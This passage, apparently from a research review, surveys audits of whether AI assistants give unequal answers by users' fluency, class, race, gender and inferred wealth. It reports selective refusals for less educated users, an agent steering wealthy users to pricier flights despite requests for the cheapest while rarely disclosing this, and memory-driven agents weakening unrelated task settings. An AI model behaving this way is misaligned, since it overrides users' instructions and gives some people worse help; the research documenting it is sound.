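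The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but they tended to mirror weaknesses in organisation and vocabulary. Someone who uses an assistant because their English is weak may therefore make a poorly organised request for an email and get back one that is grammatical but also poorly organised.

More fluent requests also got better answers overall. Each extra point on a dimension was associated with answer quality 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. If the relationship is linear, the difference between the lowest and highest levels of one dimension is 0.12 to 0.42 points. By comparison, making a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points.

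Some of this gap may not be differential treatment. Requests with low content scores are vague or underdeveloped, so they give the model less information. The language model that graded the answers could see an accurate translation of the original request, so it could mark down an answer for missing details that the weaker version had never made clear. Human reviewers found that the translations generally kept the original meaning, scoring them 4.13 out of 5 on average, but some meaning may still have been lost.

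The result for mechanics is harder to attribute to unclear requests, because bad spelling and punctuation usually leave a request understandable. Mechanics had one of the larger effects on answer quality, and the effect stayed positive when the researchers compared pairs of requests with similar meanings. In that comparison, however, better grammar went with slightly worse answers. The evidence for a fluency penalty is therefore fairly good overall but mixed for its individual parts.

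### Class and career advice

Names can suggest class as well as gender. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) built 118 profiles using Chilean first names and surnames associated with high or low social status. They asked GPT-4o mini and two generations of Qwen for practical advice in Spanish in nine areas, including health, law, travel and employment. Each message began with "Mi nombre es" ("My name is") and the name.

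Most differences were small and not statistically significant. The main exception was employment, where GPT-4o mini gave more positive-sounding career advice to people with high-status names (d = 0.48). At that effect size, a randomly chosen answer to a high-status name would sound more positive than one to a low-status name about 63% of the time. A second model also rated the high-status answers more helpful (more complete, specific and practical), but by a smaller margin (d = 0.26).

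Answers to people with low-status names contained more hedges, such as "perhaps", and more boosters, such as "certainly". Abeliuk and colleagues interpret this as a patronising tone. They may be right, but hedges and boosters normally have opposite effects on how confident a text sounds, and the researchers did not ask readers how the answers came across.

The older Qwen model reversed the main result, giving more positive employment advice to people with low-status names (d = 0.37). The newer one showed no significant difference in sentiment, hedges or boosters. The researchers did not correct for testing many combinations of area, model and measure, so one area could stand out partly by chance. The reversal makes it hard to claim that language models in general favour the upper class, but people with low-status names who use GPT-4o mini could still get less positive advice.

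Career advice also differed in an audit that stated the user's identity outright. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 thirty requests for career advice from eight types of professional, who varied by age, gender and whether they were US-born or immigrants. Neither model refused anyone. GPT-4 hedged more with younger men than with older US-born women (d = 0.50 when the younger men were US-born), and Llama was less positive towards older immigrant women than towards younger immigrant men (d = 0.39).

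The gap in hedging is smaller than it sounds, at about one extra hedge in every two or three answers. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues also compared every pair of identities on four measures, which makes 112 comparisons per model. They did not correct for the number of tests, so five or six would be expected to be significant by chance. They present their findings as exploratory, which seems right.

### Library services

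Libraries are a useful test because human librarians have been documented serving people unequally. In a 2006 audit by Shachaf and Horowitz, enquiries signed with African American or Arab-sounding names received less complete and less courteous replies than those signed with White-sounding names. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received emails that asked, for example, where a university's sports team got its name, and that ended with the sender's name and role.

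The researchers trained simple classifiers to guess the sender's group from the words in each reply, rather than grading the replies. If a classifier does no better than chance, it has detected no difference between the replies to each group. For the six racial and ethnic groups, the only significant result was for Llama 3.1, where one classifier reached 18.6% accuracy against a chance level of 16.7%. For sex, the only significant result was again for Llama 3.1, at 55% against a chance level of 50%. The difference was in the greeting, where Llama wrote "dear" in 66% of replies to women and 48% of replies to men.

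Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Responsible Intelligence in Practice*, repeated the test with three smaller open-weight models and added public library requests, such as how to upload a CV or recover an email password. None of the 18 tests for race or ethnicity was significant. The sex difference in Llama 3.1 reappeared in the academic emails but not in the public library requests.

This differs from the human record and agrees with what OpenAI found for names. The null result for race is weaker than it looks, however. The researchers chose first names by sex alone, so only the surname could signal race. Many American surnames are common in several groups, and hardly any are distinctive of people of "two or more races", so a model can't treat these groups differently when it can't tell them apart by name. The classifiers also looked only at which common words appeared, so they could miss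 a reply that used the usual vocabulary but gave a wrong date. Wang, Clark and Peña warn that dialect or an explicit statement of identity might produce biases that names did not.

Role made a much clearer difference. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifiers identified the sender's role from six options about half the time, three times the chance rate. Models used the word "research" more with professors, graduate students and outside users than with undergraduates, and varied their greetings and thanks by role. The 2025 paper treats this as ordinary professional courtesy, which is plausible for greetings. Word counts don't show whether professors also received more complete answers than undergraduates.

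### Whether the differences form a ranking

These differences would amount to an implicit ranking only if the same people consistently got worse answers. The pattern is most consistent for education and command of standard English. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 both answered science questions less accurately when the user seemed less educated, models did worse on questions in non-standard dialects, and less fluent requests received poorer answers across the FABLE models. The audits use different signals and measures, but their results mostly agree. One exception is Llama 3, which scored better for an uneducated American than for an educated one. Part of the FABLE gap may come from unclear requests.

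The ranking of users by race or gender changes with the type of question. In the audit by Kearney and colleagues, Llama recommended higher salaries to women than to men and gave women more favourable legal information, but was less likely to tell women they qualified for benefits. Black users received lower salary recommendations than White users, yet Qwen gave them more favourable legal information. For medical advice, it is unclear which group is treated better, because sending someone to a doctor can be careful or needlessly alarming.

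Llama and Qwen tended to favour the same demographic groups when giving medical advice (correlation 0.68) and political facts (0.81), but on legal information, groups that one model favoured tended to do worse with the other (−0.52). Averaging the two models' legal results would hide both biases, even though a person who uses only one model would still experience its bias.

The gaps also differ by type of outcome. The largest are in accuracy, but they vary greatly by model. Only one model refused much more often, and it did so for users who were both foreign and less educated. Differences in tone are common in career advice, but they are usually modest and inconsistent in direction. Differences in detail are harder to judge because helpfulness is graded by models whose scores correlate only moderately with human ratings. In the Chilean audit the correlation was 0.42, so a small gap in helpfulness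 scores could partly reflect bias in the grading model.

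## Whether the audit findings hold in real conversations

Critics of counterfactual audits object that the results may depend on which user signal the researcher picks, and that real users rarely reveal who they are as clearly as the invented users in audits do. Two papers from January 2026 tested the first objection, and a June study tested what happens with real chat histories.

### Different signals for the same group

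In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, asking for medical, salary and legal advice where the right answer did not depend on the user's race or gender. They signalled race and gender with a first name, an explicit note such as "User is a Black male", or an earlier chat by a real person from that demographic group. They also signalled race by rewriting requests in African American English.

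The way a user's race was signalled affected the model's answers more than which race was signalled. For each question, the shift is how far a signal moved the answer from the one the model gave with no signal. Shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when both groups were signalled in the same way, but shifts for a single group signalled in different ways correlated at only 0.66.

The direction of the gap also depended on the signal. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two signals produced statistically clear racial gaps in opposite directions. This also happened for gender in eight of the nine. If the direction that most signals agreed on is taken as correct, an auditor who used only one signal would get the direction wrong in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

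These figures sound worse than they are. They measure disagreement with a majority vote among signals, and the majority could itself be wrong. Many of the gaps are also tiny. Names and chat histories mostly produced nearly equal outcomes for Black and White users.

One reason for the inconsistency is that the models rarely infer race from some of the signals. When Tonneau and colleagues asked them to guess the user's race, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified Black users over 99% of the time from an explicit note, but only 14.5% and 9.7% of the time, respectively, from dialect, and under 2% from an earlier chat. Another reason is that the signals change more than the apparent race of the user. Rewriting a request in dialect changes its grammar and reading level, and adding an old chat makes the context much longer. The third model, OLMo 2, never guessed that a writer of African American English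 was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models, so OLMo 2 was apparently responding to the wording itself.

Abeliuk and colleagues reply that such inconsistency is expected, because a name and a stated identity give a model different amounts of information. That seems right, but if each signal has its own effect, no single number describes how a model treats Black users, and an audit of names measures only the effect of names.

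### Blunt signals and larger gaps

The other January paper, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), compared six signals of user identity on seven models. It covered eight tasks, including medical advice and judging who was at fault in a quarrel, and three traits (age, gender and ethnicity), for 24 combinations of task and trait. Answers differed significantly between groups in 20 combinations when users stated their identity in the message, in 9 with real chat histories, and in 1 with a name in the company's instructions to the model.

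The models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users, but only when the user's age was stated. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat such a statement as a hint that the user wants a tailored answer. They conclude that blunt signals, which are rare in ordinary use, may exaggerate the problem. In their test of chat histories, they represented each group with only five conversations and did not control the topics, so some of the nine differences may come from the particular conversations chosen.

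The 26-point fall in accuracy for a less educated Iranian user came from a test that stated the user's background in a biography, so it probably overstates the effect on someone who never mentions their schooling. OpenAI found almost no effect using first names, which may understate the effect in real conversations.

Most audits also do not test the app itself. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people paste the same questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When the researchers asked for company recommendations through the developer interface, which has no memory of the user, the models named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in people's own accounts. Some of that difference may come from instructions built into the apps rather than from personal data, and varied answers are not necessarily unequal. But even if an audit finds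 no gap through the developer interface, customers may still see one in the app.

### Advice after real chats

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, June 2026) repeated the chat-history audit by Kearney and colleagues on a larger scale. It used more than 34,000 real conversations, some from the same dataset, and a sample of the same questions.

The gaps were small. Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two furthest apart was $360 on average and $571 at most. On the yes-or-no questions, no gap exceeded five percentage points. Education, which produced some of the clearest gaps in earlier audits, was among the traits that mattered least. Those audits mostly scored the accuracy or quality of answers rather than the advice given, so both results can be true.

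The models were also poor at inferring users' traits. The researchers gave Kimi K2.6, the most capable model they tested, one conversation at a time and asked it to guess seven traits. Its guesses were more accurate than always naming the most common group for only two traits, gender and English proficiency. The researchers had switched off its reasoning mode, which may have lowered its accuracy. Classifiers that read the internal state of two smaller models did somewhat better than guessing, but still performed badly.

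Individual conversations, by contrast, could change salary advice by as much as $20,000. That isn't a fair comparison with the group figures, because averaging over a group smooths out extremes. A better one takes pairs of users and asks how far apart their recommended salaries are. These are the average differences for Google's Gemma 3:

| | Same demographic group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
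| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,678 | $1,681 |

A change of topic adds about $180 to the difference, and a change of group adds $14 or less. Most of the difference remains when topic and group are both the same, so the 22 broad topic labels miss a lot. Finer labels did better in the larger dataset, which had 560 set opening questions. There, a regression with topic as its strongest predictor accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary advice. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommendations, and those about tight budgets or looking for work led to lower ones.

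A user's group predicts this kind of advice poorly, and much less well than the subject of the earlier chat does. However, one conversation reveals far less than a user profile built up over months, and most people in the larger dataset started from a question the researchers supplied, which weakens any link between who they were and what they discussed. For traits recorded in both datasets, significant group differences appeared in 28% of comparisons in the larger dataset and 48% in the other, where people had more freedom to choose a topic. The datasets differ in other ways, but this gap would be expected if part of the group difference comes from people's choice of subject.

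### Stereotypes that models hold but do not apply

A model can also recognise a user's background and give the same advice anyway. A blogger tested this informally on GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. The models readily stereotyped fictional characters known only by name, with José earning about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000. But when users named José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for all four.

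In another test, one user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same salary question. Gemini recommended $147,500 to one and $145,000 to the other, although it later estimated the first user's income at $800,000 or more and the second's at about $85,000. Claude showed a similar pattern, and GPT declined to estimate an income.

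Requests about taste were different. Cheerful book requests with an emoji tended to get romances, and blunt ones thrillers and science fiction. The blogger guesses that training has taught models to ignore a user's identity where using it would look like discrimination, and to use it where doing so would look like tailoring.

The samples were small, and an emoji may reflect a reader's taste regardless of gender. The 2% salary gap could easily be random variation. Still, the experiment shows why finding that a model can infer someone's class isn't enough to tell whether the inference affects its advice. In the same blogger's tests of three small open models, artificially strengthening the internal representation of high status raised salary recommendations by 141%, so inferred status can drive advice when nothing counteracts it.

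### How people of different classes write to assistants

The finding about topics is less reassuring if people of different classes ask chatbots about different topics. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in Britain and the United States, who placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder and supplied 6,482 requests they had sent to chatbots.

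Some subjects, such as health and translation, came up in every class, but others differed by class. On money, a lower-class participant asked about "the best way to reduce my debt", while an upper-class one asked "how long should I invest for?" On work, one wanted jobs that could be done from home without experience or a degree, and another wanted a cover letter for a communication manager. Travel planning formed a distinct group of requests only in the upper class. These subjects are close to those that lowered and raised salary advice in the June study, although nobody has yet tested, on the same people, whether class affects the subjects they raise and those subjects then change the advice they get.

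Wording also differed by class. Requests averaged 27.0 words among lower-class users, 22.3 among middle-class users and 18.4 among upper-class users, whose language was also slightly more abstract. According to the paper's abstract, lower-class users say "hello" and "thank you" more often, but that difference was not statistically significant. A simple classifier trained on the words in the requests predicted users' class better than a baseline that always picked the most common class (a score of 39 out of 100, against 25), but it was far from reliable.

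Differences in style alone can be slight. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Reddit posts from communities about poverty and frugality with posts from communities about pastimes such as golf and sailing. One standard readability formula put the first set at a US school grade of 7.04 and the second at 7.18. How people instruct an assistant also varies modestly with education. In a randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that better-educated participants gave more detailed guidance on how to approach a task, by 0.17 standard deviations.

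How a user writes can affect the answer they get. In a January report on real use of Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that the education level of responses tends to match that of the user's input. It is unclear from the report whether this is good tailoring or whether people who write simply get less substantive answers. In medicine, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that differences in language style or gender changed models' treatment recommendations more than they changed clinicians' when the clinical content stayed the same.

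*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of Italian speakers, found, however, that education and income affect who starts using chatbots but have no consistent influence on how people use them afterwards. Topic also explains only part of the group differences in the June study. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their regressions, the influence of demographic traits fell by about 14%. Finer differences in subject or wording may account for some of the rest.

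### Unequal advice without any use of group membership

Suppose an assistant remembers each user's last conversation and is then asked what salary to request for a particular job. It suggests $58,000 if that conversation was about debt and $60,000 if it was about travel. It has no information about class and makes no guess. Among working-class users, 70% last talked about debt and 30% about travel. Among upper-class users the shares are reversed. The average recommendations are:

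working class: 0.7 × $58,000 + 0.3 × $60,000 = $58,600

upper class: 0.3 × $58,000 + 0.7 × $60,000 = $59,400

The working-class average is $800 lower, although any two users with the same last topic get identical advice. The gap equals the difference in shares (0.4) multiplied by the effect of the topic ($2,000). A large topic effect can therefore produce a small group gap, such as $200 if the shares differed by only ten percentage points.

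An auditor who changed only the user's name would find nothing wrong with this assistant. The topic of conversation is acting as a proxy for class, though an earlier chat about debt has no bearing on what the job should pay. An upper-class user in debt also loses $2,000, so the assistant is sorting people by their recent troubles, which leads to the class differences.

### What an audit can establish

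A counterfactual audit can show that a particular signal changed a particular model's answers, which is enough to expose a fault such as Claude 3 Opus's selective refusals. It cannot measure the gap between real groups of users, because that also depends on how often members of each group send the signal and how else their questions differ.

Abeliuk and colleagues describe a trade-off between using identical wording for every user and matching requests by topic. Identical wording isolates the signal, but real users word their requests differently. Matching by topic is more realistic but leaves more possible causes for any difference in the answers. Studies of real chats come closer to measuring the gap that people experience, but its cause is harder to identify. If working-class users got worse advice in such a study, researchers would still need to find out whether the cause was their vocabulary,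 their subject or something the model had inferred about them.

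## Remembered status and inferred wealth

Most counterfactual audits give the model a user signal once, whereas a user profile includes it in every conversation. For example, someone disputing a parking fine in March might mention that money is tight, and the assistant might save a note about it. When they ask for a flight in June, the note is part of the context. It can stay there, whatever the subject, until someone deletes it or the software stops including it.

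A memory system can also change the meaning of a remark when saving it. For example, "Money is tight this month" can become "prefers the cheapest option". Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, ran simulated conversations through three widely used memory systems. The systems often dropped the context in which a preference had come up and stored it as a general instruction.

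An assistant can also turn a faint signal into an explicit one by inferring a trait from a chat and writing it in a note. Later answers then depend on that explicit statement, and audits have tended to find larger gaps when signals are explicit.

Some drawbacks of a profile affect everyone who has one. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that profiles and retrieved memories made 13 models worse in three ways: needless personal references (by 45.9% on average), a narrower range of suggestions (41.7%) and excessive agreement with the user (61.7%). A profile produces an implicit ranking only if it disadvantages some people more than others.

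### Privileged and disadvantaged profiles

*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu et al., 2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, with and without a user profile in the instructions. In one question, Kevin, who has been in his job for a few years, unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion. The model must choose whether he is most likely to feel pride, relief, joy, hope or guilt, and the correct answer is joy. Kevin is not the user, so the user's circumstances should make no difference. Human reviewers looked for questions whose answers might reasonably depend on who was asking, and the researchers dropped nine of the original 42, leaving 33.

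The researchers wrote a privileged and a disadvantaged version of each of thirty profiles. In one pair, the privileged historian is a white man who holds an endowed chair at an Ivy League university and owns a private library of first editions. The disadvantaged historian is a Black woman who teaches at three community colleges and sells her blood plasma to pay for library loans. The contrast is extreme and mixes wealth with race, sex, family and connections, so the results can't show which of these mattered.

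The table gives the percentage of correct answers for nine of the models.

| Model | No profile | Privileged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.9 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.8 | 64.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
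| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

For several models, whether the user had a profile affected scores more than whether that profile was privileged or disadvantaged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost almost 11 points with a privileged profile and less than 3 more with a disadvantaged one. With 33 questions, 3 points is about one question.

Six models were significantly more accurate for privileged users, by 1.3 to 5.2 points. These six also scored highest without a profile, so confusion in weak models does not explain their gaps. Qwen2.5 7B had the largest gap, 6.9 points, but it was more accurate for disadvantaged users. The other eight models showed no significant difference between the two groups, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, improved with either kind of profile.

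A second experiment used 81 plainer profiles that combined gender, age, religion and race. No group consistently got worse results. Mistral Large 2 was about 6 points less accurate for Muslim users than for Christian users. A small DeepSeek model was less accurate for Christian users, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In a third experiment, the user asked for advice about their own feelings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave women worse advice than men, although the gap shrank by about two thirds when the model reasoned before answering. DeepSeek-R1 gave women slightly better advice than men.

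So there is some evidence that the strongest models rank users by overall social position, but not much that they rank them by any single trait. Fang and colleagues presented the work at a conference in July 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025. It's also unclear how well a wrong answer about Kevin predicts the help a distressed user would get.

### Remarks that affect other subjects

Two studies from 2026 tested whether stored remarks influence decisions they have nothing to do with. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, simulated 100 exchanges between a user and each of six models, with three memory systems. The user mostly asked ordinary knowledge questions. In up to 30% of them, on average, another model had worked in a prejudiced remark, for instance by blaming a setback at work on some group of people. Every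 20 exchanges, the researchers paused and had the model score people in scenarios about pay, credit, trust and so on, where only the person's group varied. They measured unfairness as the spread between groups:

spread = √(average of (group's mean score − overall mean)²)

Two groups with mean scores of 60 and 70, for example, have a spread of 5.

DeepSeek-V3.1's spread rose by 5.65 over 80 exchanges with one memory system and the highest rate of prejudiced remarks. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed fairly stable. So did Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, perhaps because it made less use of its context. When the researchers injected only one kind of prejudice, other kinds of bias rose in 70% of comparisons. About half would rise by chance, so the tendency is real but moderate. Remarks about age, however, often reduced the other biases.

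The people scored in this study are strangers, such as job applicants, rather than the user. The study therefore shows only that a remark on one subject can affect judgements on another, not that memory leads a model to rank its own users.

Dabas and colleagues looked at what happens to the user's own tasks. They studied agents, which are assistants that act through other software, such as a payment system or a code repository. An agent has to choose settings when it uses such a tool. A user's habit of skimming novels, for example, is no reason to choose "quick" over "comprehensive" checks before merging a large product catalogue. The researchers built 105 professional tasks and paired each with memories of an irrelevant personal trait, such as impatience or thrift. They then counted how many critical settings changed for the worse:

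degradation rate = critical settings that got worse ÷ all critical settings

Across eight models, the rate was 38% to 83% with trait memories and 5% to 12% with neutral ones. Mixing a small share of trait memories into neutral ones could produce nearly the full effect. In a test based on the specification of a real project-management tool, memories of thrift led the agent to lower the priority of a fraud fix from high to low.

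These rates don't measure how often this happens in practice, because the researchers refined each task over several attempts to make the effect as large as possible, using GPT-5.2 as the target. Part of the effect came from shared vocabulary, as when a memory mentions "economy" travel and the task has a setting called "economy". After the researchers swapped memories between tasks to remove such overlaps, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4.

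Thrift is the trait that bears most directly on status. People with less money probably mention saving it more often, and in the survey by Bassignana and colleagues, lower-class users asked about reducing debt. If their assistants respond by choosing cheaper service tiers for their work, these users would get worse results and struggle to discover why. Nobody has tested this whole sequence.

### Testing whether agents price by wealth

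Even when a user hasn't expressed thrift, an agent may infer what they can afford and choose accordingly. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), a September study from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, tested this in about 325,000 trials with 13 models.

The agents shopped for flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), health insurance ($85 to $1,350 a month) and doctoral programmes in computer science. Each catalogue had 200 invented options. An agent chose which five to recommend but could not change the prices.

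The 32 personas were all called Alex. They differed in five respects, each with two levels: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every combination appeared once (2⁵ = 32), which put 16 personas on each side of every attribute. The price gap is

Δ = average price recommended to the 16 wealthy personas − average price recommended to the 16 poor ones

The other four attributes are balanced between the two sides, so they cancel out. Each persona made four kinds of request: a neutral one, one for the cheapest option, one for the best quality and one with a firm limit, such as a flight under $200.

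The researchers also varied how the agent got information about Alex. In the main condition, it could look up each attribute with a tool. In other conditions, it read Alex's email, had the whole profile in its context from the start (as with a memory feature), or had no information about Alex. The table shows the gaps for seven models.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year | Flights, whole profile in context |
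|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 | $136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | too few valid answers | $249 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 | $154 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 | $153 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 | $134 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 | $12 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 | $64 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier personas in every domain with enough valid answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect, averaging d = 0.85 across the three domains. Two models had tiny flight gaps for different reasons. Qwen3.5-2B looked up Alex's finances in only 30% of trials, whereas GPT-5-nano did so in 87% but mostly did not use the information.

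Access to email was enough to produce a flight gap. Each inbox held ten messages, two per attribute, with the same subject lines for rich and poor users. Under "Your Annual Tax Filing", the wealthy version of Alex had capital gains of $847,000 and the poor version had wages of $31,400. When agents could see only the subject lines, no model showed a significant flight gap. When they could open two messages, Opus's gap was $248, larger than when it had direct access to the profile. With the full inbox, the gap fell to $59. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed a similar pattern and opened both financial emails first in 97% of trials. Reading the other eight messages seems to have weakened the impression of wealth.

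### Who moves, and by how much

A gap between rich and poor could arise because the agent shows the rich costlier options, because it shows the poor cheaper ones, or both. Priyanshu and colleagues separated these by comparing each group with the recommendations an agent made when it knew nothing about the user. For flights, the average shifts were:

wealthy users: +$85

poor users: −$51

total gap: $85 + $51 = $136

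About 63% of the gap (85 ÷ 136) therefore comes from moving wealthy users up. For insurance, the shifts were +$172 and −$14 a month, so moving wealthy users up accounts for about 92% of the gap.

The asymmetry grew when the researchers used each option's rank in the catalogue instead of its price. Ranks are evenly spaced, whereas expensive options are spread over a wider price range than cheap ones, which could exaggerate upward moves. On neutral requests for flights and insurance, recommendations moved up by 35.9 percentile points for wealthy users and down by 2.4 for poor users, and the latter is not distinguishable from zero. Doctoral programmes showed the opposite pattern, with recommendations moving down by 3.2 points for poor users and 1.0 for wealthy ones. The baseline without user information has only about 200 trials per domain, so the split between upward and downward moves is less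 certain than the total gap between wealthy and poor users.

### Requests for the cheapest flight

When the user asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy personas and $128 to poor ones. Each average covers five flights, so even a perfect answer would average more than the $91 minimum. The $128 average shows that the model could find cheap flights. It rarely told wealthy users that it had considered anything besides cost.

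GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did far better, with gaps of $21 and $20. Opus's $198 average covers all four kinds of request, so most of it must come from requests that left the price open. Opus assumed wealthy users wanted more expensive options when they hadn't said, but largely followed their instructions when they had. Priyanshu and colleagues use the term "adversarial delegation" for the general problem of an agent using what it knows about its user against that user's interests, which describes Gemini 2.5 Flash much better than it describes Opus.

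A numerical limit worked better than the word "cheapest", bringing the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The limit itself explains part of this, because an agent that obeys a $200 cap can choose only between $91 and $200, so the gap cannot exceed $109. Still, a traveller who wants a cheap flight is better off naming a figure than asking for the cheapest.

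### Hiding parts of the profile

The researchers also hid one attribute at a time from the agent. Hiding finances reduced the flight gap to between −$11 and +$17 across all 13 models. Hiding any other attribute usually left most of the gap in place and sometimes widened it. When the agent could not see employment, the insurance gap rose from $284 to $317 a month for Opus and from $217 to $246 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

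The paper's introduction reports that GPT-5.5's insurance gap rises by 40%, from $122 to $171, when employment is hidden, but a later passage gives $151 for hiding either employment or neighbourhood. The full results in the appendix confirm the $171 figure for employment and give $131 for neighbourhood. The $151 figure matches neither result but equals their average.

The success of hiding finances is weak evidence that it would work for real users, because the study's design almost guarantees that result. Every combination of attributes appears once, so half of the wealthy personas work in hourly or entry-level jobs and half live in poor neighbourhoods. Once finances are hidden, nothing in the profile indicates which personas are wealthy, so the gap has to be close to zero. An agent could still steer heavily based on job or neighbourhood without affecting this measure. Among real people,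 job and neighbourhood are good proxies for income, so hiding someone's bank balance would probably leave much of the gap in place.

The test is artificial in other ways too. Its personas are simply rich or poor, unlike real people, and a plain label may have a stronger effect than a realistic income would. Each trial was a single request with a neutral system prompt, and no agent had memories built up over months.

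### Whether the price gap harms anyone

The case for the agents is that the gap reflects tailoring, which a good travel agent also does. People with more money often prefer direct flights and better seats, and the more expensive insurance plans had lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer does) and broader cover. A wealthy user who dislikes the suggestions can ask for cheaper ones. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that their data can't rule out tailoring, except in the requests with a stated preference.

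The case against is that a user who can pay more may not want to. Plenty of rich people are careful with money, and an agent that has read a tax return has learned only what the user can afford. The user also doesn't see the list that a stranger would have got, so they have no reason to object and can't easily correct the agent's guess about their preferences. That seems a serious problem even if the guess is usually right. When the user has asked for the cheapest flight, there is little left to guess, so Gemini's extra $208 is plainly a failure.

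A cheaper flight to the same city probably helps poorer users. Insurance recommendations are harder to judge because the monthly premium is only part of the cost. Suppose one plan costs $150 a month with a $7,000 deductible, and another costs $350 with a $1,000 deductible. The first saves $2,400 a year in premiums, but someone who needs $10,000 of treatment would pay $6,000 more under its deductible and end up $3,600 worse off (ignoring any charges beyond the deductible). Measured by the price gap, the first plan is the cheaper recommendation either way. On average the agents barely lowered premiums for poor users, which makes this less worrying, but some people who are ill could still have received bad advice.

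When recommending doctoral programmes, agents tended to suggest fully funded places to poor applicants and higher-ranked programmes to wealthy ones. Funding is sensible advice for almost anyone, but a poor applicant who never hears about the more prestigious options may lose more in the long run than a rich traveller who overpays for a flight.

### Salary advice

Salary advice is easier to judge because people rarely benefit from asking for less, though asking for too much can lose an offer. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025), users stated their sex, ethnicity or migrant status and asked four models what salary to request in Denver. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 showed a significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. Women often got lower figures than men, and refugees mostly got lower figures than expatriates.

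The researchers then combined the traits with the highest and lowest average recommendations. A "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. They chose this pair because it was the most extreme, so the result is a poor guide to typical users. Their more important point is that an assistant with memory can collect all those traits over many conversations, even though hardly anyone would list them in one question.

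An assistant's answer can also depend on who is asking because the assistant takes that person's side, as a human adviser would. For example, *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o recommended about $22,000 more on average when the new employee asked than when the employer did. An assistant can therefore treat users very differently without ranking them.

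*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on gender. The study sent 80,000 queries to four models, changing only the candidate's first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher amounts to men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B ($1,594) and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($15,915), with effect sizes from d = 0.14 to 0.56. Sonnet raises the average gap to $5,820, from roughly $2,500 across the other three models.

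The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men. The odds ratio for remote work was 2.32, so if the models prioritized it for 50% of men, they would do so for about 70% of women. The differences closely matched 500 American adults' ratings of whether each item suited a caregiver or a breadwinner.

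One defence is that the models predict what women and men tend to want. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has expressed no preference is still discrimination, even when the average is accurate, and that such advice may help keep the average unchanged. The defence is partly convincing for parental leave, because many users would welcome the reminder. It is much weaker for salary, because a woman who cares more about flexible hours has no obvious reason to ask for less money before negotiations begin.

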